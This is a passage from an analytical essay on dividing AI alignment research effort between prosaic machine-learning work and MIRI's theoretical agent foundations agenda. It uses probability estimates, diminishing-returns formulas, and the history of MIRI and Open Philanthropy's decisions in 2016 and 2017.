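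Part of Christiano's optimism came from how other problems had turned out. He said that many algorithmic problems that are not provably impossible can be solved with a year of effort, and many more with ten or a hundred years. Very few clean problems stay unsolved for long, so a handful of failed attempts shouldn't persuade anyone that a problem is insoluble. This is reasonable for clean problems, but alignment may not be one, and Christiano accepted that messy problems are more likely to need a great deal of work. By his account, MIRI was pessimistic partly because doing something right is usually harder than doing it at all, and a large, chaotic organisation has to get all the extra steps right.

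He also argued that proof that prosaic AGI can't be aligned would be extremely valuable. If it can't be, people can't build it first and catch up on alignment later, and avoiding a catastrophe depends on their agreeing to hold back. He thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence before they seriously considered holding back or building AI differently. Prosaic research therefore has some value even if MIRI was right, because serious attempts that fail are a likely source of that evidence.

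If aligning current methods is infeasible, that also strengthens the case for method-independent research less than one might expect. If transformative AI is about to come from systems nobody can align, a theory of a better kind of system is useful only if people stop and build that kind instead. The pessimists at MIRI seem to have come close to this view. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a commentator's account, describes MIRI's leaders as trying to stop AGI research entirely, while Christiano and others with long experience remain much less pessimistic.

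Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that MIRI and Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a means of building a different AI from scratch. Researchers might instead use that understanding to align a neural network whose builders lacked it. Method-independent work would then be useful in the prosaic scenario, where most estimates give it the least value. Ngo is an agent foundations researcher and admits that he could be accused of promoting his own field. His hope also depends on a theory of intelligence applying to neural networks, which Open Philanthropy had examined nine years earlier and found unlikely.

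### Dewey's estimate

Agent Foundations is MIRI's mathematical research programme on idealised agents. One part of it, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), seeks complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. Its topics include logical uncertainty. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey (2017) gave rough probabilities that HRAD would help. He led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, and the organisation was deciding how much of MIRI's research to fund.

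| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, if researchers did little other alignment work | about 20% |
| Other research is more promising | about 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, given a reasonable amount of other work | about 10% |

Dewey based the 25% mostly on a lack of precedents. He could not find a case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design it, or predict or fix its faults. The closest work he knew was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him it inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising. He also thought that HRAD's descriptions might take too much computation to use, or might describe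 a neural network correctly without showing how it would fail. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the systems of 2017.

He reached 20% by also considering how few AI researchers supported HRAD. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five HRAD papers in 2016. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy thought the reviews overall suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research.

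The 75% is for research Dewey called "learning to reason from humans", an idea he took largely from Christiano. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve of, so a very harmful decision would have to come from a chain of steps that people had endorsed. He thought this would almost certainly apply to early advanced AI, since it resembles ordinary machine learning, but he called his arguments for it "pretty loose".

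The last step, from 20% to 10%, is not a simple multiplication. If HRAD helped only when other research failed, and the two were unrelated, the answer would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. Dewey's 10% needs a further assumption. One possibility is that HRAD sometimes helps even when the other research succeeds:

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 7% ≈ 10%

Another reading is that HRAD never helps when the other research succeeds, but has a 40% chance of helping when it fails, perhaps because the same obstacles that defeat the other research make theory more useful. That also gives 10% overall. Dewey didn't choose between the two readings, which lead to different plans. On the second reading, a planner should expand HRAD quickly if prosaic work starts to fail.

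All of these figures except the 75% concern HRAD's usefulness once it is mature or available to apply. They leave out the chance that it matures in time. If that chance is 50%, the 10% falls to 5%.

Several of these estimates also depend on judgements about people. Dewey said that the enthusiasm of MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful and early to see the risk, significantly raised the lowest probability he was willing to give. He thought it would be a mistake to put only 1% on their being closer to the truth than he was. His technical advisers' views lowered his estimate, and were probably his biggest piece of evidence on how AI researchers regarded HRAD. Two planners who read the same papers but trusted different people could easily arrive at 5% and 20%.

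### What HRAD was supposed to do

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments under Dewey's post that the summary of MIRI's reasoning was decent, but he disagreed about what it would mean for HRAD to apply. He hoped for basic theory like Shannon's and Turing's, not a complete description of an AI system, and compared it to the way Bayesian reasoning helps machine learning researchers justify their methods. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because designers who understand how a system reasons about the world have a better chance of directing that reasoning at the right problem.

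Soares also said that the mistakes he feared were small design decisions made early. His example was the choice in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing the string's length. That choice was still causing security holes decades later. The example shows how an early choice can do lasting damage, but it is weaker evidence for HRAD, since avoiding that mistake didn't require a general theory of computation.

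Another commenter offered a closer analogy. Programmers whose software runs many processes at once use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it". The logic doesn't cover memory use or the user interface, but it helps them avoid faults that are otherwise very hard to find. HRAD could be useful in the same partial way, which Dewey's search for complete descriptions would not have counted.

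MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended a write-up by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, as an account of the key motivations for HRAD. Taylor explained HRAD by distinguishing two levels of reasoning. Designers understand a system's top-level reasoning, but by default they don't understand the subsystem reasoning that the top level produces. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the designers understood the tree search and the training procedure, but not how the trained network judged a position. The distinction clarifies what MIRI feared about current methods, in which training produces most of the important reasoning. It also makes HRAD look less applicable to those methods, because a better theory of the top level may explain little of what a network has learned.

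Rice and Manheim found that people defending HRAD were often making different arguments, and separated four of them:

- **Incidental utility:** HRAD improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not it is the best research to do.
- **Deconfusion:** People cannot align advanced AI while they are so confused about agency and reasoning, and becoming less confused will help even without an exact theory.
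- **Precise specification:** An exact theory of rationality will let people build at least one aligned AI from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** An exact theory will let people predict roughly how any AI will behave, including one whose workings nobody understands.

Prediction is by far the most demanding, since it has to work for every system, while precise specification has to work for only one. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although critics seemed to attribute that argument to MIRI. Most of the statements they collected from MIRI staff, including Soares's, were about deconfusion. Dewey's doubts about axiomatic descriptions count against the two arguments that need an exact theory, but they are only indirect evidence against deconfusion.

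Deconfusion also has critics. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that an inexact theory can support conclusions about things close to it but not the long chain of inferences that HRAD would need to reach a real AI system. Others pointed out that machine learning research also makes people less confused, an objection that has become stronger as researchers have gained more capable systems to study.

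Having several arguments raises the chance that at least one is right, but by less than the sum of their individual chances. Suppose deconfusion and precise specification each have a 10% chance of working and prediction has 2%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 21%. If they tend to succeed or fail together, it is closer to 10%.

Rice and Manheim's summary also includes the condition that machine learning approaches to safety are unlikely to succeed. That condition makes sense for someone arguing that HRAD should be the top priority. A planner deciding only where to place the next researcher doesn't need it, and even incidental utility may be enough.

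### Whether the comparison was fair

Wei Dai, commenting on Dewey's post, suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's partly because fewer people had criticized it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. Some people had looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections, so each might have found one problem, thought it manageable and never learned of the problems others had found. In a later comment, he noted that Christiano seemed to have become less optimistic about parts of his approach during 2016.

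Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and he was already writing code. He also thought that many of his problems would eventually arise in MIRI's approach, since an idealised reasoner can generalise badly for much the same reasons as a neural network. Dewey added that he found it much easier to understand why Christiano thought his own approach was promising than to understand anything beyond the basic case for HRAD.

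Dai's objection still has some force, because a new proposal usually loses some of its appeal as people examine it. A planner can allow for this by lowering the 75%. At 50%, the chance that HRAD helps rises from 10% to about 13% if it sometimes helps alongside successful prosaic work, and to 20% if it helps only when prosaic work fails. Neither increase is enough to make HRAD the better bet.

Commenters also questioned the choice of judges. The four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and all of them had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach to alignment. One reply was that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside the organisation. Ngo is harsher in *What just happened?* (2026), arguing that Dewey deferred to the taste of researchers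 who did not yet take the risk from AGI seriously. That criticism is unfair to the advisers, who were working on that risk, though it may be fair to the field at large. The advisers' shared background is the better objection, because agreement among people who think alike is weaker evidence.

The value of theoretical research also depends on whether early systems reveal their faults. Dewey expected that if a lack of basic theory was dangerous, some of the resulting failures would appear in weaker systems, and researchers could then turn to HRAD. One commenter agreed that this was likely if AI improved gradually, but thought HRAD would be more valuable if progress came suddenly, because people would have to get the fundamentals right the first time. Another pointed out that even during gradual progress, a misaligned system might behave well while it depended on human cooperation. Dewey had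 accepted that some failures would stay hidden in this way. A planner who expects few warnings should place more value on having theory ready early.

### Filling in the table

Dewey's 10% is an average over both scenarios, so it has to be split into a figure for each before going into the table. If current methods have a 50% chance of leading to transformative AI, for instance, the 10% could be an average of 5% if they do and 15% if they don't. The estimates below use these figures and also assume a 50% chance that HRAD matures in time, a 40% chance that prosaic work succeeds in its own scenario, and transfer of 25%. The last three figures are illustrative, though 40% is a little above Christiano's minimum of one in three.

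| | Current methods | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosaic bet** | 40% | 10% |
| **HRAD** | 2.5% | 7.5% |

With these figures, prosaic work is more useful in both columns. In the second column, however, HRAD would be more useful if transfer were below about 19%. Christiano called the similarities important but put no number on them, so a planner would gain most from further evidence about transfer.

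The table compares whole bodies of work, but a planner is usually deciding where one more person should work. Dewey wanted to support some HRAD research despite his 10% estimate, because he expected other researchers and funders to neglect it. One commenter thought that a topic with a 10% chance of being decisive should have as many people as are available. That would be right if they had nothing better to work on, but most of them could also do prosaic research.

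## Turning the estimates into shares of effort

How a planner should divide a field's effort depends on the odds of each scenario, on leverage, and on how quickly returns diminish. Call a scenario's probability multiplied by its leverage its weight. If a fraction x of all effort goes to prosaic work and the rest goes to the hedge, the value of the portfolio is

V = w₁ f(x) + w₂ f(1 − x)

Here w₁ is the weight of the prosaic scenario, w₂ is the weight of the other one, and f(x) is how much good an amount of effort x does in the scenario it suits. The formula assumes for now that neither kind of work is any use in the other scenario. At the best split, moving a researcher from one side to the other gains nothing, so the next unit of effort must be worth the same on both sides:

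w₁ f′(x) = w₂ f′(1 − x)

With constant returns, f(x) = x, the next unit of effort is always worth w₁ on one bet and w₂ on the other. Unless the weights are equal, the planner should put everything on the bet with the larger weight, even if it leads by only 51 to 49.

With logarithmic returns, f(x) = ln x, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. The next unit is worth w₁/x on one side and w₂/(1 − x) on the other, and these are equal when

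x = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

Each share is then proportional to probability times leverage.

Between these two cases are curves of the form f(x) = x^a, with a between 0 and 1, where each doubling of effort multiplies the value by 2^a. Equal marginal values now require

x / (1 − x) = (w₁ / w₂)^(1/(1 − a))

If a is 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the planner compares the squares of the weights. The larger bet's share grows as a approaches 1, and the split approaches the logarithmic one as a approaches 0. The table lists the prosaic share first.

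| Returns to effort | 70% against 30%, equal leverage | 10% with leverage 10, against 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| x^0.5 | 84 / 16 | 55 / 45 |
| x^0.3 | 77 / 23 | 54 / 46 |
| Logarithmic | 70 / 30 | 53 / 47 |

The last column combines two of Christiano's figures from 2016, his lower bound of 10% on the probability of prosaic AGI and his guess that alignment work matters ten times as much if AI arrives early. The weights are 0.1 × 10 = 1 for prosaic work and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for work on unknown methods. Under logarithmic returns, prosaic work gets 1/1.9, or 53%, of the effort, so a 10% chance of prosaic AGI seems to justify devoting about half the field to it.

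But this misuses the factor of ten, because Christiano was comparing early AI with late AI, not prosaic AI with other AI. The two comparisons are the same only if all prosaic AI arrives early and all other AI arrives late. In the earlier example about timelines, 80% of early AI and 30% of late AI was prosaic. If an hour of work counts as 1 when AI is late and 10 when it is early, it averages 5.8 when AI is prosaic and 2.0 when it isn't, so the leverage of the prosaic scenario is about 3. A 10% chance of prosaic AI then gives prosaic work 25% of the field.

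### How well the logarithmic assumption holds

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made a general case for logarithmic returns in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). He applies the law to any area with many disparate problems, such as a research field, over what he calls a reasonable range of resources.

Cotton-Barratt's theoretical argument assumes a field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with harder problems no more valuable than easier ones. About as many problems take 100 to 1,000 hours as take 10 to 100 hours, so if researchers solve the easiest first, the second batch takes ten times as much work for the same total benefit. He gets a similar curve if researchers choose the problems with the most benefit for the effort. If they work on every problem in parallel, returns fall more slowly. In one of his examples,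 with 100 problems that are each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort divides the value of the next unit by 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic law. A factor of 1.4 corresponds to a curve with *a* of about 0.5. He suspected this was an artefact of the model, since in most fields the list of open questions grows as people work on it.

Some evidence suggests that the law holds. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has followed a roughly straight line while spending rose exponentially, as the law predicts, though he says it is unclear whether a shortage of easy discoveries explains the whole pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed the same law in 1978, because first-rate scientific discoveries seemed to arrive at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially.

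Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested this law on 19th-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total workforce. The law held except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square-root curve (a = 0.5) seemed to fit better. The relationship also varied a lot between periods. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that counting eminent people is a crude way to measure progress.

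Alignment is a young field, so the square-root curve may describe it better than the logarithm. Alignment may also break the theory's assumption that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. Cotton-Barratt recommends a separate model for that case, with a single problem of unknown difficulty. The chance that the next unit of effort solves it is k/z, where z is all the effort so far and k is a constant. Expected returns in this model are also logarithmic. A planner can therefore use the logarithmic rule as a default and the square-root rule as a check. At 70/30 odds, the hedge would then get between 16% and 30% of the effort.

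In this model z includes past effort, so the shares should apply to all the work done before transformative AI arrives, not only to this year's staff. If a field has spent 900 researcher-years on prosaic work and 100 on the hedge, expects to add 500 more, and wants a 70/30 split overall, the hedge needs 450 of the 1,500 and should receive 350 of the next 500. This calculation counts past work at full value, which overvalues it if some of it concerned systems nobody uses any more.

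The choice of curve also affects how many hedges to pursue. "Something else" might mean three different architectures with a 10% chance each. Under the logarithmic rule, three specialised bets would get 10% of the effort each, so the total would still be 30%. Under the square-root rule, each would get about 2%, and the total would fall from 16% to 6%, because that rule gives disproportionately little to unlikely options. A single method-independent bet that worked for all three would still get 16%. This is an argument for general theory, provided that the theory does apply to all three architectures.

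### Work that counts in both scenarios

The formulas so far assume no transfer. Suppose instead that 20% of method-independent work is also useful if AI is prosaic. With 70/30 odds, logarithmic returns and a hedge share of h, the useful effort in the prosaic scenario is (1 − h) + 0.2h, and the planner maximises

0.7 ln(1 − 0.8h) + 0.3 ln h

The best h is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The hedge gets more because some of the work helps either way.

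Transfer in the other direction shrinks the hedge. If 20% of prosaic work is useful when AI is not prosaic, the planner maximises

0.7 ln(1 − h) + 0.3 ln(0.2 + 0.8h)

and the prosaic share is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, which leaves 12.5% for the hedge. If both transfers are 20%, the hedge gets 20%.

Transfer from prosaic work matters more than any other number here. If transfer is 25%, the illustrative figure used earlier for prosaic work, the hedge falls to about 7%. At 30% it falls to zero, because prosaic work already covers the other scenario well enough. Someone who expects some transfer, as Christiano did, but can't say whether it is nearer 10% or 30% doesn't yet know whether to hold a dedicated hedge.

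These calculations treat the two kinds of work as partial substitutes. If they instead study separate problems, with no overlap in results, each has its own logarithmic returns, and its share of effort is proportional to its average usefulness across the two scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier illustrative estimates, prosaic work had a 40% chance of helping if AI is prosaic and 10% if it isn't, while HRAD had 2.5% and 7.5%. With a 70% chance that AI is prosaic, the averages are 31% and 4%, so HRAD gets 11% of the effort. HRAD gets a share even though prosaic work is more useful in both scenarios, because the first few people on HRAD can take its most promising problems, while the thousandth prosaic researcher has to take what is left.

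### Where the next researcher should go

Suppose the hedge should have 30% of the field's effort and has 3%. Under logarithmic returns, without transfer, the next unit is worth

(0.30 / 0.03) / (0.70 / 0.97) ≈ 14

times as much in the hedge as in prosaic work.

The 14-fold advantage depends heavily on the assumptions. If returns follow a square-root curve and the ideal share is still 30%, the advantage is the square root of 14, or about 3.7. The advantage also shrinks if some prosaic work carries over to the non-prosaic scenario. If 20% does, with logarithmic returns and 70/30 odds as before, the effort that counts in that scenario is 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.97, or about 22% of the total instead of 3%. Another unit of hedge work then adds 0.3/0.224 ≈ 1.34, and another unit of prosaic work adds 0.7/0.97 + 0.2 × 1.34 ≈ 0.99, so the advantage is about 1.4.

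On a logarithmic curve, the first few people are enormously valuable if no one has made progress on the problem, but research on other problems may already have contributed to it. The small number of people working directly on a problem is therefore a strong argument for adding more only after someone has checked how much of the other research applies.

The size of the advantage also determines how much weight to give personal fit. A researcher who is five times as productive on neural networks as on abstract theory should still move to the hedge if the advantage is 14, but not if it is 1.4. At 1.4, most other people with any clear preference should also stay where they are.

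### Limits on small shares

In all of these curves, the first person to work on a problem adds the most. In a real research group, the fifth person may add more than the first because they have four colleagues to talk to.

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) fits a model of this relationship to the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which rated the work of university departments. In the model, a group's strength is the sum of its members' contributions plus a contribution from every pair who work together. If a working pair adds as much as one person, six people in one group are worth 6 + 15 = 21, while two groups of three are worth 12 in total. Above some size, people can no longer talk to all their colleagues and the extra benefit fades. Kenna and Berche put the critical mass at half that size, about 6 people in applied mathematics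 and 13 in physics. In *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), the figure for pure mathematics is two or fewer, since even the smallest departments in the data, with four people, showed no disadvantage.

Other evidence on critical mass is mixed. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) found increasing returns over some ranges of size among German research groups in three fields, and concluded that at least some groups were too small. But *Academic research groups* (2015), which develops the same theory as Kenna and Berche, reports that several analyses of citation counts found no critical mass. Good departments also attract more staff, which would produce the same correlation, although Kenna and Berche did not think this was the main cause.

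In an institute of ten people, a 20% hedge means two researchers, and whether two are enough depends on the kind of theory they do. Two may be enough for something like pure mathematics. If the work is closer to applied mathematics, two is probably the worst choice, and the institute should either fund an existing group or build its own up to about six people. Kenna and Berche also found that new staff add most to groups above the critical mass but not yet large. A funder acting on that finding would enlarge one hedge group before starting a second.

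The funder also needs its own staff. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on each cause, with one to three others who know enough to give informed feedback. A funder that can't spare those people for the hedge will struggle to tell good theory from bad.

Talent and money can also run out at different points. Dewey wrote in 2017 that MIRI could expand its HRAD work if it had more funds, while other technical safety work generally also required a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. That favoured HRAD in the short run. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD was much less useful for that because few AI researchers liked it. A planner who wants a larger field in ten years should therefore give prosaic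 work a larger share than the formulas produce.

### Rules that do without a formula

Many people who hedge have justified doing so without calculating any shares. A good test of the rules for dividing effort is a bet that is unusual but probably worthless. For example, a group might want to align AI that runs on vats of reacting chemicals. Nobody else studies the problem, and a planner gives such machines a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the first transformative AI. In a field of a thousand people, the logarithmic rule would assign the group one person, which is probably too few to achieve anything. The square-root rule would assign it about a millionth of the effort.

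In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) proposed that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. These include assumptions about how similar future AI will be to current systems, whether to specify human values directly or learn them from data, and whether an AI will be a single agent or a set of separate modules. Her main example was MIRI, whose research she called somewhat controversial but quite useful for coverage, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

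Under this rule the chemical group's isolation counts in its favour, so whether it gets funded depends on what "reasonable" means. If any coherent assumption is reasonable, the group gets funded, along with every other eccentric project. If an assumption has to pass some minimum probability, the planner must estimate probabilities again. The rule also doesn't specify how much each line of research should get. A lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter, an idea Krakovna found interesting, would settle that, but the chemical group might still win if its science was sound.

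Her approach works better for finding gaps. The neglected assumptions she listed include AI only moderately similar to current systems, modular general AI, and less popular training methods such as evolution strategies. A planner who thinks only in terms of "prosaic" and "other" could easily miss the first.

Worldview diversification, Karnofsky's name for putting substantial resources behind each of several plausible sets of beliefs, has stricter conditions. He intended it for large funders choosing between causes as different as farm animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. It requires strongly diminishing returns within each worldview, and strong uncertainty between worldviews that all seem highly plausible, a condition the chemical group doesn't meet.

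Karnofsky guessed that in causes like AI risk, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much at the relevant margin, which corresponds to a = 0.3. He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If an even share achieves 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, putting everything into the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. The optimal split, given by the formula for x^a, puts 53% of the money into the best worldview and about 5% into each of the others, and achieves 15.7 units. Karnofsky said that diversifying did not have to mean dividing evenly, but he offered no formula.

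His other arguments don't transfer well to alignment. In its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving considers the strongest argument to be a moral one, that worldviews may value such different things that no common scale can compare them. But the prosaic bet and the hedge have the same goal and differ in their predictions about which machines people will build. When Open Philanthropy updated its approach in 2018, it considered treating worldviews either as agents who bargain or as empirical beliefs with probabilities. The two alignment bets fit the second description, so the formulas apply to them.

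Fixed budgets for each worldview can also miss changes that would be better by every worldview's standards, as Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Sempere would prefer to equalise marginal values across causes and years. If a funder with a permanent 20% hedge budget receives no good theory proposals one year, it would do better to save the money or spend it on prosaic work.

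The remaining rule is to fund an uncertain approach just enough to learn whether it is more promising than it looks. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey wanted enough HRAD research to keep producing evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI, and to give other AI researchers a chance to discover it and become advocates. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

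A pilot can be worth running even when present evidence doesn't justify working on the bet it tests. Suppose a bet has a 10% chance of being worth five times as much per unit of effort as prosaic work and a 90% chance of being worthless, with constant returns. A unit put into the bet is worth 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for prosaic work, so a planner with 100 units and no further evidence should put them all into prosaic work, for a value of 100. Now suppose a pilot that takes 5 units would reveal whether the bet is good. If it is, the planner puts the other 95 units into it too, and all 100 units, including the pilot's, produce a value of 500. If the bet is worthless, the planner puts the 95 units into prosaic work and gets 95. The average value with the pilot is 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 95 = 135.5, compared with 100 without it.

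With the same costs and payoffs, the pilot is worth running whenever the bet has more than about a 1.2% chance of being good. The chemical group, at 0.1%, falls short, while HRAD passes if Dewey's 10% is roughly right. Of the three rules, this one best handles bets that are unusual but probably worthless.

The pilot rule's weakness is that it assumes a pilot can produce evidence in time. If it can't, the average value in the 10% example is 97.5 and the pilot is a small waste. Dewey said that attempts to use complete axiomatic descriptions to predict or fix faults in existing AI systems would raise his estimate. But he did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness if advanced AI turned out very different from the systems of 2017. A hedge is most valuable in the scenario that current experiments can't test, so a planner who insists on early results will tend to cut it too soon.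 The pilot rule is therefore better for setting the hedge's minimum size than its full size.

### Common errors

**Applying the field's share to oneself.** If the hedge should get 30% of the field's money but gets far less, a small funder has no reason to stop at 30% of its own grants. Suppose a funder controls 1% of the field's money and everyone else puts 3% of theirs into the hedge. Putting in 30% of its grants would bring the hedge to 3.3% of the field's money, and putting in everything would bring it only to 4%. Only a funder that controls more than about 28% of the field's money would reach the target before running out. This calculation assumes that other funders don't react. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, makes the same assumption but warns that it could be wrong in either direction, since a grant may attract other funders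 or persuade them that the problem no longer needs their money.

A planner who counts deferred opinions as independent evidence can make the hedge too small. Suppose the planner starts at even odds that current methods will be enough, then hears five researchers say they will be. If each opinion would double the odds by itself, five independent opinions raise the probability to 97%, and the logarithmic rule gives the hedge 3% of the effort. If four of the five researchers were repeating the first, the probability should be 67% and the hedge should get 33%.

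For example, in the debate over HRAD, Christiano influenced both Dewey's 75% for competing research and the technical advisers' assessment of HRAD, so anyone who adds those two to Christiano's own optimism counts his opinion three times. It helps to ask each person what they would have thought without hearing from the others, though few people can answer that accurately.

A hedge adds less when it tends to fail in the same circumstances as the main bet. Suppose the main bet has a 40% chance of success and the hedge has 10%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. If the hedge succeeds only when the main bet fails, the chance is 50%. If the hedge succeeds only when the main bet does too, the chance stays at 40% and the hedge adds nothing, however different it looks from the main bet.

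Christiano argued that many of the problems in his approach would also arise in MIRI's. For example, both need a way to break thinking down into smaller steps and a definition of what people would want after careful reflection. He presented this as good news about how widely MIRI's research might apply. The overlap does help research transfer between the two approaches, but it also makes pursuing both a weaker hedge, because an obstacle that defeated his approach might defeat MIRI's as well.

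Two research approaches can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their ideas. Both may need ten more years, or both may depend on AI companies adopting the results. If prosaic methods need ten years and the theoretical work meant as a hedge needs fifteen, neither will be ready if a breakthrough produces dangerous AI in five years, and changing the split between them won't help.

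## How MIRI and Open Philanthropy divided their resources, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 MIRI had to decide what its researchers should work on, and Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to fund them. Both organisations published their reasons at the time, and again most times they changed course. Those reasons usually show whether they had changed their estimate of the odds of each scenario, the usefulness of the work, or what other people were funding.

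### MIRI splits its team in half

Until 2016, MIRI's technical research followed its method-independent agenda, Agent Foundations. In May of that year, MIRI announced that three people, half its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on AAMLS, its new agenda for systems that resemble current machine learning. Jessica Taylor led the work, with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch.

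MIRI had changed its estimate of the probability. Recent progress in deep learning suggested to MIRI that fairly simple neural-network methods could be very powerful and general, so it wanted to know what would follow if similar methods produced AGI. It called the project an initial inquiry.

AAMLS listed eight problems. One was to make a classifier detect when its training data don't determine the right label. If every tank in the training pictures is under a cloudy sky and every picture without a tank is sunny, the classifier should ask a person how to label a tank in sunshine. Another was to limit side effects, so that a machine told to build a house for a homeless family doesn't tear down the neighbours' houses for materials. A third was to give a system a goal about the world instead of a goal about its own sensors, which it could satisfy by fooling them.

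AAMLS belongs with the prosaic bet if classified by the architecture it assumed. But MIRI did not regard it as prosaic alignment in Christiano's sense, because MIRI still expected that aligning such a system would require deep new insights into intelligence. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the full agenda that summer, said the work would help most if advanced AI was fairly near and descended fairly directly from current machine learning.

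MIRI gave no odds for that scenario. Under the logarithmic rule, an even split is right when the two scenarios have equal weight. A 25% chance of early AI built with current methods would justify an even split if work mattered three times as much in that scenario, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. But the rule assumes that neither kind of work is useful in the other scenario, and MIRI designed Agent Foundations to apply to any architecture. If MIRI had expected that work to be equally useful everywhere, it would have had little reason to start a second agenda. The split therefore suggests that MIRI had doubts about how much its existing theory would help with neural networks.

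MIRI also considered other researchers' work. A team led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, had just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda for experiments on present-day systems. MIRI positioned AAMLS between that agenda and its own earlier one, as theory about future machine learning systems. In its strategy for that year, MIRI argued that almost nobody else would study the long-term and poorly understood parts of alignment. It also hoped the new agenda would draw machine learning researchers into alignment, a benefit the share formulas leave out.

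### Why the machine learning half produced little

By August 2016 MIRI had named five people to work on AAMLS and six to work on the main Agent Foundations topics. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), executive director Nate Soares scored progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

| Research area | Agenda | Forecast for 2016 | Result for 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
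| Logical uncertainty and learning about a world one is part of | Agent Foundations | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | Agent Foundations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | Agent Foundations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors | Mostly AAMLS | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | Mostly AAMLS | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both AAMLS areas fell short of the forecast, and Soares did not expect them to do better in 2017. He was rating his own organisation's work, but any leniency should have raised all five scores. The older agenda had a three-year head start, which may explain some of the gap in scores.

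Taylor (2017), in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, which she said was not an official MIRI statement, attributed the slow progress mainly to the problems being very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, not because she had a strong intuition that a solution existed. The Agent Foundations problems had begun with such intuitions. Before anyone found logical induction, for example, a mathematician could already suspect that some method would assign sensible probabilities in the long run. An AAMLS problem typically began with a flawed existing method and a vague sense that people do better.

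It was also unclear what would count as a solution. Taylor was not sure that the problem of giving a system goals about the world could be stated as a recognisable mathematical problem. In retrospect, she thought her one concrete line of work, on noticing ambiguous data, looked like a dead end, though she was not confident.

She also preferred theory to experiment, and found that theory alone did not solve the AAMLS problems, so the failure is weaker evidence against the prosaic bet than it might seem. In the same period, Christiano and colleagues were successfully training agents from human feedback. MIRI had assigned mathematicians to problems that probably needed people who ran experiments, so it mostly learned that its own staff were a poor fit.

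Taylor repeatedly found other work more appealing. She spent time on logical induction, on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, on a puzzle about whether idealised learners can be trusted, and on strategy. She thought this was mostly the right choice, but admitted that it made the official account somewhat misleading, since she was still the agenda's lead. MIRI's actual split was therefore probably well short of half and half. Researchers' accounts of how they spent their weeks are better evidence of how an institute divided its effort than announced shares, which record only what managers intended.

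In its review of 2017, MIRI reported that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS because the work had proved less obviously tractable than its other research. The people doing that work had left on good terms for other projects, and their departure was the biggest reason MIRI spent less than it had planned. MIRI could have afforded to spend more, since it raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times what it raised in 2016, and spent about $2.1 million.

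### Shorter timelines and a different bet

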